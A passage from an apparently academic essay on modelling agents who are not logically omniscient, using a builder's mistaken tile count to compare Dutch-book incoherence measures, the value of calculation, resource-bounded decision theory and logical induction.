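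It is also hard to explain within the model why anyone would want a calculator. Someone who applies the formula with α = 0 is certain that her account will hold $3,100. She expects a calculator only to confirm this, so she has no reason to make even a slight effort to use one. In this respect she is like the logically omniscient agent. This picture of the biased agent is partly realistic. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017), people were overconfident about their answers to questions on exponential growth and about their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet, so they wanted less help than would have been good for them.

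But the builder has some doubt about her answer. If the modeller replaced her credences with a formula that gave 398 for certain, the modelled builder would order 400 tiles however much the supplier charged for running short, whereas the real builder would switch to 410 if the charge were high enough. The modeller could instead give her credences over several values of the parameter, including the correct one. But she would then be unsure which formula for multiplication is right, so the modeller would again need states in which a false formula is true.

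## Measuring how far mistaken beliefs can be exploited

A modeller may also want to judge how bad the builder's mistake is, however he represents it. Decision theorists often test credences by asking whether someone could exploit them and be certain to take the believer's money.

The test treats a credence as a price. Since the builder's credence in "17 × 24 = 398" is 0.9, she should be willing to pay up to $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if that sentence is true. The sentence is false, so she loses whatever she spends on the ticket. She should also be willing to sell a $1 ticket on "17 × 24 = 408" for $0.10, and she will then have to pay the buyer $1.

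A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts at her own prices but that together lose her money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such bets to argue for the probability axioms. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A trader sells her two tickets for $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

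### What the trader has to know

A trader who sells tickets on the weather needs to know only the buyer's prices to be sure of a profit, but one who sells the builder a ticket on 398 must also know that 398 is wrong. This makes the builder's loss look less like a sign of irrationality, because a trader who knows that a horse race is fixed can take money from anyone, however sensible their credences are.

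But the two traders have different advantages. The one at the racetrack knows a fact that his customer doesn't, while the other has only done a multiplication that the builder could have done herself. The builder has what Schwarz would call a problem of access rather than ignorance.

She can also lose money to a seller who knows nothing about the sum, such as a tile supplier who has only published a price list. Ordering 400 tiles instead of 410 amounts to paying $40 for a ticket worth $50 if 400 tiles are enough. She values that ticket at $45, so she buys it, and she loses the $40 because 400 tiles are not enough.

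A trader can even be sure of a profit without knowing the product. Suppose again that the builder is 99% confident in each of the three equations 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. The trader doesn't know whether any of them is right, but he sees that together they imply 17 × 24 = 408. He sells her a $1 ticket on each equation for $0.99 and buys a $1 ticket on "17 × 24 = 408" from her for $0.10.

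| | All three sums are right | One sum is wrong, and the product is not 408 |
|---|---|---|
| She pays for three tickets | −$2.97 | −$2.97 |
| Those tickets pay her | +$3.00 | +$2.00 |
| She receives for the ticket on 408 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| She pays out on that ticket | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Total | −$0.87 | −$0.87 |

If more than one sum is wrong, she loses more. This case is much closer to the rain example, because the trader uses only her prices and a connection between the sentences.

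### Allowing for credences about mathematics

If only logically possible worlds count, any credence in 408 below 1 exposes the builder to a sure loss. Seidenfeld and colleagues distinguish three strategies for allowing such credences.

One approach is to weaken the rules about how credences in different sentences must fit together. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the agent should determine which possibilities count. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, kept only the logic of "and", "or" and "not" to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so observing the anomaly could not raise Einstein's confidence in his equations. Einstein instead learned that the equations imply it. Garber therefore treats "the equations imply the anomaly" as a separate sentence,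 to which Einstein could give an intermediate credence.

If we treat "17 × 24 = 398" in the same way, as a single unit with no arithmetic inside it, Garber's rules allow a credence of 0.9 in it. But they still require Watson to give zero credence to the contradiction he was offered a bet on, because its only logical words are "and", "or" and "not".

Haim Gaifman limits the demand further by requiring credences to be coherent only within a small set of sentences that the agent is considering, given the deductions she has the resources to make. If the set contains the dimensions and the total but not the steps between them, the builder's credences meet this requirement.

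Seidenfeld and colleagues object that real people's reasoning need not follow Garber's rules or Gaifman's. Someone can miss a simple consequence of "and", or fail to connect two sentences that she is considering together. They also complain that none of these proposals includes a theory of how the agent should make decisions. Hacking's proposal can fit any pattern of reasoning, but they ask what would then distinguish coherent credences from incoherent ones.

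Another strategy is to turn the mathematical question into an ordinary statistical one. It uses the Statistician's Stooge, a character invented by I. J. Good who sees all the data but passes on only part of it. Suppose a statistician wants to know the sixth decimal digit of pi. The Stooge draws a square inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, so a random point in the circle falls inside the square with probability 2/π. The Stooge picks 10¹⁶ random points in the circle and reports how many landed in "a certain region", without saying which. The statistician can be uncertain about the region's size without incoherence, and her estimate narrows as the reports come in. In the example, a fraction 0.63661977 of the points land inside, and the Stooge can tell her that her probability that the digit is 2 should be above 0.999.

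This works only because the Stooge hides that the region is a square inside a circle. If she knew that, the standard theory would require her to know the digit already. To instruct the Stooge, she would also have to describe exactly which mathematical facts she is overlooking, and it is unclear how anyone could do that.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and then measure how incoherent it is. Rounding a set of probabilities to either two or ten decimal places can break the probability axioms, but the two violations seem unlikely to be equally bad.

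### Computing a rate of incoherence

A sure loss of $20 isn't worse than a sure loss of $0.20 if the trader simply made the bets a hundred times bigger. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets:

rate of incoherence = the largest value, over all the stakes the trader could choose, of (guaranteed loss) / (total size of the bets)

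In the rain example, suppose the size of a ticket is its face value. With two $1 tickets, the guaranteed loss is $0.20 and the total size is $2, so the ratio is 0.1. If instead the ticket on rain is for $1.20 and the other is for $1, she pays $1.32 and gets back at most $1.20. Her guaranteed loss is then $0.12 on a total size of $2.20, and the ratio falls to about 0.05. Equal stakes give the trader the highest ratio, so the rate is 0.1.

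Other measures of size include the most that she, or the trader, could lose on each ticket. The choice of measure makes a big difference when the ticket is about arithmetic.

| Size of a ticket | Rain and no rain, each at 0.6 | 398 at 0.9 | 398 at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most she could lose | 0.20 / 1.20 ≈ 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| The most the trader could lose | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Face value | 0.20 / 2 = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

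The ticket on 398 never pays, so she always loses the whole price, which is also the most she could lose. Dividing her loss by that maximum gives a rate of 1 whether she paid $0.90 or $0.01. Dividing by the most the trader could lose also gives 1, because the trader can't lose anything on this ticket and Schervish and colleagues set the rate at 1 in that case. Only dividing by the ticket's face value distinguishes a builder who is confident in 398 from one who barely suspects it might be right. Seidenfeld and colleagues use face value for failures of mathematical omniscience.

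Schervish and colleagues have found no interpretation of face value in terms of betting, whereas the maximum losses are deposits that a cautious casino might require. Face value also depends on the units. The builder expects to need 0.9 × 398 + 0.1 × 408 = 399 tiles, so for $399 she would sell a contract that pays $1 for each tile needed, and she would lose $9. If the contract paid $1 for every ten tiles, she would lose $0.90. The rate is therefore 9 for the first contract and 0.9 for the second, although the mistake is the same. This doesn't trouble Schervish and colleagues, since an incoherent person might price the two contracts inconsistently anyway, but it means a modeller should compare people only on the same kind of contract.

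The trader who combined the builder's three sums made $0.87 on four $1 tickets, a rate of about 0.22 per dollar of face value. No other choice of stakes on those tickets guarantees him a better rate.

Grading incoherence lets us advise people who are already incoherent. Suppose the builder is sure that the product is 398, 408 or 418, but prices the three tickets at $0.50, $0.20 and $0.10. A trader can buy all three from her for $0.80 and collect $1. Someone then asks her to price a ticket on 398, with a refund if the answer is 418. The standard rule for a coherent person is to divide her credence in 398 by her total credence in 398 and 408. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if the builder follows this rule even though her prices are incoherent, and quotes 0.5 / 0.7, or about $0.71, she doesn't increase her guaranteed loss as a proportion of the most she could lose.

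### Losing by one's own lights

Pettigrew defends Hacking's approach by asking in which worlds a loss must occur to count as sure. A Dutch book shows that some other choice would have been better "whatever happens", which means in every world in some set. If the set contained only the actual world, any bet on a horse that went on to lose would be irrational, however good the odds. This would confuse the rational choice with the one that turns out best. The set of all really possible worlds is still too small. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so no really possible world contains one without the other, but it isn't irrational for someone who has never heard this to bet on a difference between them.

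Pettigrew concludes that being rational means doing as well as you can from your own limited perspective. The relevant worlds are therefore those you have not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. If another choice is better than yours in all of those worlds, you are failing by your own standards.

A theorem of de Finetti's tells us which credences escape a sure loss for any given set of worlds. Write each world as a list of 1s and 0s, with 1 for each true sentence and 0 for each false one. The credences are safe exactly when they are a weighted average of these lists. For the builder, before she checks her work, there are two worlds: (1, 0), where the product is 398, and (0, 1), where it is 408. Her credences are safe because

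(0.9, 0.1) = 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1)

A builder with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 can be exploited, because her credences add up to 1.1, while every weighted average of the two lists adds up to 1. A trader can sell her both tickets for $1.10 and never pay out more than $1. He only needs to know that 17 × 24 has one value, which she knows too. On Hacking's view, what is left of incoherence is this kind of sure loss, which follows from what the agent already knows.

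Pettigrew doesn't endorse the argument from betting, which has many critics, but he shows that an argument from accuracy gives the same result. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Credences of 0.9 in 398 and 0.2 in 408 score 0.05 if the product is 398 and 1.45 if it is 408. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 score 0.045 and 1.445, so they are more accurate in both cases, and the builder could see this without placing a bet.

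The trader who combines her three sums is an intermediate case. Until she notices that the sums together give 408, she has not ruled out a world where all three are right and the product is something else, so her credences can't be exploited. Once she notices, her credences expose her to the loss of $0.87, even if she still slightly doubts each sum.

On this account, nobody has to be certain of a logical truth merely because it is one. But if the builder works through the calculation, rules out 398, and keeps her credence of 0.9 out of habit, she is irrational even by this relaxed standard. Pettigrew still requires certainty about every logical truth from an ideal agent who can reason instantly and without effort, because she has no excuse for leaving a logical question unanswered. She might still be ignorant of the weather, because gathering evidence would take resources.

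Some philosophers dislike standards that vary from person to person. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a debate about this between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr argues that there is no principled way to decide which limitations excuse a mistake, since most people would excuse a poor memory but not a habit of delusional reasoning. Thorstad would excuse only the fixed features of a person's mind, such as the capacity of her working memory. Lopez-Wild finds Hacking and Pettigrew's reply to the problem of omniscience compelling, and points out that the ideal standard has its own drawback, since a careful planner and someone who lives by horoscopes both fail to meet it.

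A graded measure can separate those two people while keeping the ideal standard as its zero point. It can also separate the builder from a colleague whose credence in 398 is only 0.3, whereas both pass Pettigrew's test until they check the sum. I think Pettigrew's test shows whether the builder is reasoning badly with what she has worked out, while a graded measure shows how much her mistake could cost her.

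### Traders with limited computing power

A trader who doesn't know the product may still be able to rule out some wrong answers. Suppose he casts out nines, comparing remainders after division by 9. The answer 398 fails this check, so he can safely sell the builder a ticket on it. If he only checked the last digit, he would find nothing wrong with 398.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets when everyone's computing power is limited. He argues that it makes no sense to ask for the best price of a ticket on a single mathematical sentence, because that price is $1 if the sentence is true and $0 if it isn't. Even a very simple program could have that answer written into it. His model therefore evaluates a method for pricing tickets on a whole class of questions, such as all multiplications of a certain length.

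Judging a method by its worst case doesn't help either, because a method that can't solve every problem then does best by assigning probability 1/2 to everything. MacFie instead compares methods by their average score on the questions likely to come up, and considers only methods that run within the available time.

To represent trading, let f(x) be the price that a method gives for asset x, F(x) what the asset finally pays, and g(x) the number of units the trader buys, which is negative if he sells. His gain is

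the sum, over all assets x of a given size, of g(x) × (F(x) − f(x))

With unlimited computing power, the trader could work out every F(x) and buy whatever is underpriced. MacFie requires the trader to choose g with limited resources too. The prices are exploitable only if some trader within those limits can make money from them.

Suppose the builder will pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if her quick estimate is right, but only 60% of her estimates are right. A trader who can't multiply can sell her a ticket on every estimate and make $0.30 per ticket on average. A trader who casts out nines can sell only when an estimate fails his check, and make $0.90 each time with no risk. He will miss some errors, such as 480 for 408, because swapping digits doesn't change the remainder after division by 9.

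MacFie cites a result that suggests traders may be able to exploit prices even if they are no better at computing than the person who sets them. The result concerns a problem called SAT, which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" makes a given logical formula true. Suppose a polynomial-time method sets the prices, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. Then, unless P = NP, traders who also have only polynomial time can make more than some fixed amount for infinitely many lengths of formula. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and whether this is true is still an open question. The result concerns ever-longer formulas, so it doesn't establish whether anyone could exploit a particular builder today.

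### What to report about the builder

A bare verdict of "incoherent" leaves out who could exploit her and how much they could gain. For a builder who is 99% sure of each of the three sums, a modeller could report these rates by face value:

| Trader | What he needs to know | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compares her prices for 398 and 408 | The product has only one value | 0 |
| Combines her prices for the steps | The three sums together give 408 | 0.22 |
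| Casts out nines | 398 is wrong | 0.9 |
| Multiplies | The product is 408 | 0.9 |

The report should also specify how much calculation the builder has done. When she had three possible slips in mind, her doubts about the steps added up to her doubt about 408, so the trader who combines them can't profit. A trader who knows the product can exploit her at a rate of 0.9 at first, 0.75 after her apprentice remarks that 17 × 20 = 340, and zero once she has finished the calculation.

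The modeller needs to know the stakes to convert a rate into a dollar loss. With a $50 charge for running short and a rate of 0.9, she values the extra ten tiles at only $5, although they would save her $50. She would turn them down at any price above $5, so her mistake can cost her at most $45 on this floor. At the supplier's actual prices, it costs her $40.

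## Deciding when further calculation is worth its cost

The builder could avoid losing $40 by checking the sum before she orders. A modeller can treat the check as a third option. Suppose the builder trusts herself to get the right answer if she recounts on paper. She will then order 400 tiles if the answer is 398 and 410 if it is 408.

| | Floor needs 398 tiles (credence 0.9) | Floor needs 408 tiles (credence 0.1) | Expected cost |
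|---|---|---|---|
| Order 400 now | $400 | $450 | $405 |
| Order 410 now | $410 | $410 | $410 |
| Recount, then order | $400 | $410 | $401 |

The recount lowers her expected cost from $405 to 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $410 = $401, so it is worth $4 to her. In fact it would save her $40, because she would find that the floor needs 408 tiles and pay $410 instead of $450.

This calculation works only because the table includes a column for an impossible state. In the standard model, which leaves out such states, recounting or using the calculator on the counter has no value.

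### How a mistake distorts the value of a check

The builder undervalues the recount because she uses her mistaken credences to predict its result. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it will confirm 398, although a correct recount is certain to give 408.

Let p be her credence in 408. If p is below 0.2, she would order 400 tiles without a recount, at an expected cost of $400 + $50p. Recounting first lowers the expected cost to $400 + $10p, so the recount seems worth $40p. If p is above 0.2, she would order 410 tiles without a recount, at a cost of $410, so the recount seems worth $410 − ($400 + $10p), or $10 − $10p.

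| Credence in 408 | Order without a recount | What a recount seems worth | What it would actually save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | $0 | $40 |
| 0.1 | 400 | $4 | $40 |
| 0.25 | 410 | $7.50 | $0 |
| 1 | 410 | $0 | $0 |

A builder who is certain that her count of 398 is right sees no point in a recount, although it would save her $40. She would be just as certain if she had counted 408, the correct number, and had no need to recount. So she cannot use her confidence to tell whether she needs to check.

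A mistaken agent can also pay too much for a check. When the apprentice remarked that 17 × 20 = 340, the builder's credence in 408 rose to 0.25 and she switched to the larger order. A recount now seems worth $7.50 to her, more than before, but it would save her nothing because she is already placing the right order.

She also needs to estimate how reliable the recount is. Suppose she thinks a second attempt in her head would give the right number 90% of the time and the wrong one of the two numbers otherwise. The recount is then worth only $2.70 to her. If she thinks it would be right less than about 69% of the time, it is worth nothing, because she would order 400 tiles even if she got 408.

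### Counting the cost of thinking

Repeating a count takes time. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should account for the time and effort of thinking when she maximizes expected utility. His proposal dates from a lecture he gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, later reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good 1992). He eventually called this standard type II rationality, to distinguish it from the ordinary kind, which ignores the time and effort of thinking.

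Suppose the builder's time is worth $1 a minute. A three-minute recount costs $3 and seems worth $4, so she should do it. If the recount took five minutes, she should order 400 tiles without checking, although checking would actually have left her $35 better off. She can therefore meet Good's standard and still lose money through a mistake she could have corrected.

In 1967 Good proved a theorem about information that costs nothing. If an agent maximizes expected utility and updates by conditioning, then

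[the sum, over all possible results e, of Pr(e) × (the best expected utility available after e)] ≥ the best expected utility available now

Philosophers sometimes call the advice never to refuse free information Good's Principle. The agent can follow it safely because she can always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. On the traditional view that Wheeler describes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, which the agent should weigh against the benefit of a better choice.

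The theorem applies to a recount if the builder's states include one where the product is 398. But the formula uses her own probabilities, so the theorem guarantees only that a free recount never looks harmful to her, not that she values it correctly.

### Deciding whether to decide

Savage suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking might lead to paradox, and it does seem to start a regress. To find out that a recount is worth $4, the builder has to subtract 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $410 from $405, which is at least as hard as multiplying 17 by 24. Perhaps she should first consider whether this calculation is worth doing, but that takes time too.

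Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes a problem for economists who model imperfect choices. If an agent can't find the best action, it seems inconsistent to assume that she can find the best procedure for choosing one. Yet economists often explain an imperfect choice by saying that the agent used the best procedure available, given the resources that calculation takes.

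In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can read the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so the modeller needs some impossible states. The agent can also try to test the number, but may not know how long a test takes or whether the calculator can handle it, so the modeller has to add states for that uncertainty too. This uncertainty makes further options worth considering, such as buying a book of algorithms, and the agent may be unsure how useful the book would be.

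Lipman looks for a point at which the modeller can stop. He needs a set of options and a set of states such that:

- the states cover everything the agent is uncertain about, including how well each option would work
- the options include every available way of reducing that uncertainty

Adding a level for every number 0, 1, 2 and so on may not be enough, because a procedure that performs one calculation from each level in turn doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond all the finite levels. He proves that it eventually reaches a stage with nothing left to add, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single calculation can reveal.

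Only the modeller has to think about this sequence. The agent picks the option that seems best, and Lipman suggests there is nothing else the agent could do. The builder's options would include ordering 400 tiles, recounting, and estimating how long a recount would take. She can choose among them on a gut feeling, without working out that a recount is worth $4.

This answer shows that a modeller can consistently describe an agent as both limited and optimizing. It doesn't predict whether the builder will recount, because the proof doesn't show how to construct the states and takes the agent's impressions of her options as given. Lipman acknowledges that explaining those impressions is hard, and that they can depend on how the options are presented. A player with 45,000 strategies listed in rows will probably notice that the strategy in row 1 is worse than the one in row 2, but she may miss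 this if the better strategy is in row 20,000.

### Choosing a program

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give a more concrete model. The agent chooses a program, formally a Turing machine, that reads some input and selects an action. The agent's utility depends on the action and on the program's complexity, which can represent its running time, its memory use, or how hard the program is to think of.

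Their main example is a question about whether a number is prime. The agent wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. Halpern and colleagues expect many people to pass unless the number is easy. However, someone who has credence q in the likelier answer and cares only about expected money should give that answer whenever

$1,000 × q − $1,000 × (1 − q) > $1

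This holds if q is above 0.5005, so she should pass only if she is almost perfectly undecided. People who pass more often than that must care about something else, such as avoiding a large loss.

The formal version in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) makes passing more attractive and adds a deadline. The numbers are below 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. A right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but the agent loses 10 if the program takes more than 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. Halpern and Pass don't give a value for a wrong answer, so assume it is −10. Suppose the agent thinks a particular number has a 50% chance of being prime, and is considering four programs.

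| Program | What she believes about it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | It finishes in time | 1 |
| Answer "not prime" at once | It finishes in time and has a 1/2 chance of being right | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0 |
| Run a short test, and pass if that doesn't settle it | It finishes in time and has a 1/4 chance of settling the question correctly | 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 1 = 3.25 |
| Run a full test | It is always right and has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time | 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 6.67 |

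She chooses the full test. If it actually takes too long, she ends up with 0 and would have done better to pass.

Her false beliefs are in the states. Each state specifies whether the number is prime, what each program will output, and how long each program will take. The expected utility of a program M is

the sum, over all states s, of Pr(s) × u(M's output in s, whether that output is right in s, M's running time in s)

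All of these are mathematical facts, so any state that gets one wrong is impossible. Halpern and colleagues say they need such states to represent mistaken beliefs. Their model therefore keeps impossible worlds and adds a way to compare the agent's possible responses to her uncertainty.

Without these states, the choice would be trivial. A very short program can print "prime", and another can print "not prime". Both are fast, and one of them is correct. A logically omniscient agent who has seen the number would pick the correct one without needing a test.

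The model can also assign a dollar value to help with a calculation. In one example, a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so an analysis that ignores computing time gives them no value. But if the agent has time to try only 2²⁰ combinations, the digits raise her chance of opening the safe from 1 in 2²⁰ to certainty, and the expected value of her attempt from about $0.95 to $1,000,000.

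As with the recount, the price she will pay for help depends on beliefs that may be wrong. Suppose someone offers her a program that always tests for primes correctly and in time. If she thinks the numbers are random, the program is worth less than 1 to her, because only about 4% of numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime and she can answer "not prime" every time. Halpern and Pass calculate that it is worth close to 9 if she thinks half the numbers are prime. If half of them are prime but she believes they are random, always answering "not prime" earns her 0 on average, and she would refuse to pay even 1 for a program that would gain her 10.

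An agent may also keep a false belief partly because checking it further takes effort. Halpern and colleagues describe two people who start with slightly different opinions about whether someone is guilty and have the same evidence to read. Reading takes effort, so each stops when confident enough. If the early evidence points the wrong way, one of them may stop there, while the other reads on and reaches the right conclusion. Both stopped at a sensible point given the effort of reading, but they now disagree more than they did at the start.

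This model still assumes that the agent finds the best program with no penalty for searching, so it relies on something like Lipman's answer to the regress. Penalizing programs that are hard to think of makes the assumption more realistic, but the agent must then compare those penalties, and the model doesn't penalize that comparison.

### Cutting a decision tree short

An agent can also save effort by looking only part of the way ahead. A decision tree is a diagram of possible sequences of choices and chance events. To solve it, the agent works backwards from the ends of the branches, taking the average value at each chance event and the highest value at each of her own choices. If the tree is too big for this, she has to cut some branches short.

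In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) assigns to each point where the tree is cut off the agent's estimate of the value she would have calculated if she had been able to work through the missing branches. The agent then solves the shortened tree in the usual way. Hammond argues that the standard justifications for maximizing expected utility still apply to this tree.

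Chess is his clearest example. With best play from both sides, every position is a win, a draw or a loss for White, with a value of 1, 0 or −1. Nobody can calculate that value for most positions. The exceptions are mainly positions with a short forced result and positions with at most seven pieces, for which computer tables give perfect play (Hammond 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

Suppose White is considering two moves and looks one reply ahead:

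- After move A, Black can reach positions that White values at 0.3 or 0.1.
- After move B, Black can reach positions that White values at 0.6 or −0.2.

Black will choose the reply with the lower value each time, so move A seems worth 0.1 and move B seems worth −0.2. White plays A. But if the position she valued at 0.1 is really lost for her and both positions after B are draws, she has chosen a losing move when she could have drawn.

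White's mistake is a wrong number at a cut in the tree, so the modeller doesn't need to describe an impossible chess position. The builder's tree can likewise be cut after "order 400", with an estimated cost of $405 instead of the true $450. But this estimate doesn't determine how she will react when the apprentice mentions that 17 × 20 = 340.

A player can estimate a position's value by simulating many partly random games from it and averaging the results. The average can be badly wrong if White wins only by playing one exact sequence of moves. She could instead look further ahead before cutting off the search. After each move, she can also discard the branches that are no longer reachable and use the time to examine the rest more closely.

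The economist Herbert Simon described people as *satisficing*, or settling for a good enough option. Hammond thinks this idea applies better to the choice of a model. The agent settles for a tree with enough detail, then picks the best option in it. The tree may lack branches she hasn't thought of, and Hammond calls it "enlivening" when a tree grows in ways she couldn't fully predict. He gives no formula for when to stop adding detail. A skilled chess player has to judge which continuations are likely, or likely to change the result, and that judgement can be wrong.

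In a 2006 game against the computer program Deep Fritz, the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, made a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next move. He had planned it several turns earlier, and he told reporters that he kept "recalculating, again, and again" before he "blundered mate in one". Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become fixed on his plan and failed to update his picture of the board. His king could have escaped if it had been one square to the side.

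The builder may repeat the slip that gave her 398 when she recounts. She will then get 398 again, save nothing, and probably become more confident in it. A calculator is a better check because it is unlikely to produce the same error.

### When no affordable program is always right

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that when evidence is complicated, no program can choose well in every case in a reasonable time, even if there are only two states and two actions. The proofs rely on widely believed but unproved assumptions about computation, such as P ≠ NP.

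Suppose again that the client will choose between the 17 by 23 room and the 17 by 24 room, and that the builder now knows 400 tiles are enough only for the smaller one. The client enters his choice into a computer program that takes some random steps and prints a code. The builder sees the code and can read the program's instructions. To update her credences, she needs to know how likely each room was to produce that code. The instructions determine those probabilities, but she has to calculate them.

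Liu considers methods that run in polynomial time relative to the combined length of the instructions and the code. Unless one action is best in every state, no such method always finds the best action. The proof uses the fact that a small difference in probability can change which order is right. At the supplier's prices, the builder should switch to 410 tiles when her credence in the larger room exceeds 0.2. Someone could write a program that puts her credence just above 0.2 if more than half of the possible inputs make a certain logical formula true, and just below 0.2 otherwise. A method that always found the right order would therefore solve a counting problem that computer scientists believe is intractable.

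Accepting a slightly worse choice doesn't help much. Suppose the builder has $500 for tiles and keeps whatever is left.

| | 17 by 23 room | 17 by 24 room |
|---|---|---|
| Order 400 | $100 | $50 |
| Order 410 | $90 | $90 |
| Best possible | $100 | $90 |

If she ignores the code and always orders 410 tiles, she keeps at least 90% of the best possible amount. By Liu's theorem, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 90% of the best expected amount for every program and code unless P = NP. This is true even if each program can print only two different codes.

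The builder could lower her standard again and accept good results on average, with a small chance of failure. Sampling then works if the number of possible codes is small enough. She runs the client's program many times for each room, counts how often each code appears, and uses those frequencies as her probabilities. She may misinterpret a very rare code, but this hardly affects her average result. If the program can print a vast number of codes, the one she received may never appear in her samples. Liu shows that no efficient method then does reliably better than ignoring the code.

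These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular program may be easy to interpret. If a builder misreads one of the hard codes, this doesn't show that she chose a bad method or stopped thinking too soon, because every method she could feasibly use fails on some codes. This doesn't excuse a mistake about 17 × 24, which she could have worked out on paper in a minute or two.

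## Revising beliefs as calculation proceeds

Suppose the builder starts to recount with a pencil. A theory of rational belief should cover how her credences change as she works.

Two of the earlier models include a rule for revising beliefs as calculation proceeds. One deletes the impossible states that a step refutes, and the other conditions every row of an access table. Neither rule accounts for how many steps the agent has time for, and neither covers sums she will never finish.

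### Counting the steps

If someone's credences must respect every obvious logical step at every moment, they must also respect every chain of such steps, which again requires her to be logically omniscient. Skipper and Bjerring accept this in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* and conclude that the requirement is misplaced. They hold that a person shows her logical competence in the conclusions she can reach by reasoning, rather than in how her credences fit together at one time.

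They measure the agent's ability with a number, n. The modeller chooses a set of inference rules, and A *n-entails* B if the agent can get from A to B by applying those rules at most n times. The chain from the floor's dimensions to 408 has four steps. If each step counts as one application of a rule, the dimensions 3-entail that the floor needs 340 + 68 tiles and 4-entail that it needs 408.

A builder with time for one step can therefore take any single step in the chain but can't reach 408. Lipman's theorem excluded this builder by requiring transitivity. Skipper and Bjerring's relation isn't transitive, so they can include her.

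Their main theorem replaces the rule that credence never drops from a premise to its consequence:

if A n-entails B and Cr(A) = x, then some reasoning of at most n steps leads to Cr(B) ≥ x

A builder who is certain of the dimensions and can take four steps can therefore become certain of 408. The theorem allows her any credence in 408 before she starts. A second theorem is that if she can prove a tautology in n steps, she can become certain of it in n steps.

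The proofs use impossible worlds that can contain any inconsistent or incomplete set of sentences. Reasoning replaces each impossible world with a larger one that adds sentences that follow within n steps. The old world's probability moves to the new one. Possible worlds stay the same because they already contain all their consequences.

| World | Probability | Total before she reasons | Total after four steps |
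|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.9 | 398 | 398 and 408 |
| Possible | 0.1 | 408 | 408 |

The builder's credence in 408, the right answer, rises from 0.1 to 1. But in this model reasoning never removes a sentence from a world, so her credence in 398, the wrong answer, stays at 0.9. The model suits someone who only needs to add a conclusion, but the builder also has to give one up. A modeller could fix this by adding a rule that deletes any world containing two different totals.

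Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object instead that the theory covers what an agent can infer but not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory shouldn't require particular inferences. Someone who drew every conclusion she could would fill her mind with trivialities, just as someone who gathered all the evidence she could would collect a lot of junk. That seems right in general, but a builder who is about to spend $400 has a good reason to take these four steps. To explain why, the modeller has to add an account of what thinking is worth.

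### A market in sentences

Some calculations are too long for anyone to finish. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, suggests that most people asked for the 10^100th digit of pi would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, even though mathematicians had not proved that all ten are equally common in pi. Counting inference steps doesn't explain why 1/10 is a sensible answer, because no one can complete the proof that would settle the question.

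In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation based on betting. Only an omniscient agent can pass the usual sure-loss test, so they weaken it. The people betting against the agent have limited computing power, and the agent fails only if one of them can win an unlimited amount from her.

Their model has three parts:

- *A market.* On each day n, every sentence has a price between $0 and $1, which represents the agent's credence in it. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true.
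- *A deductive process.* This is a growing list of proved sentences, like a database to which mathematicians submit their proofs.
- *Traders.* A trader is a program that produces an order for each day n, based on the prices up to and including that day's, and runs in polynomial time relative to n.

A trader's shares on day n have a value under each labelling of sentences as "true" or "false" that agrees with the list so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader of this kind exploits it.

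For example, suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Before the proof appears on the list, he could in principle lose everything he has spent. Afterwards each share is worth $1, so his total gain grows by 50 cents a day without limit, and the market is not a logical inductor. If the price were wrong for only a year, his total gain would be limited and the market might still be a logical inductor.

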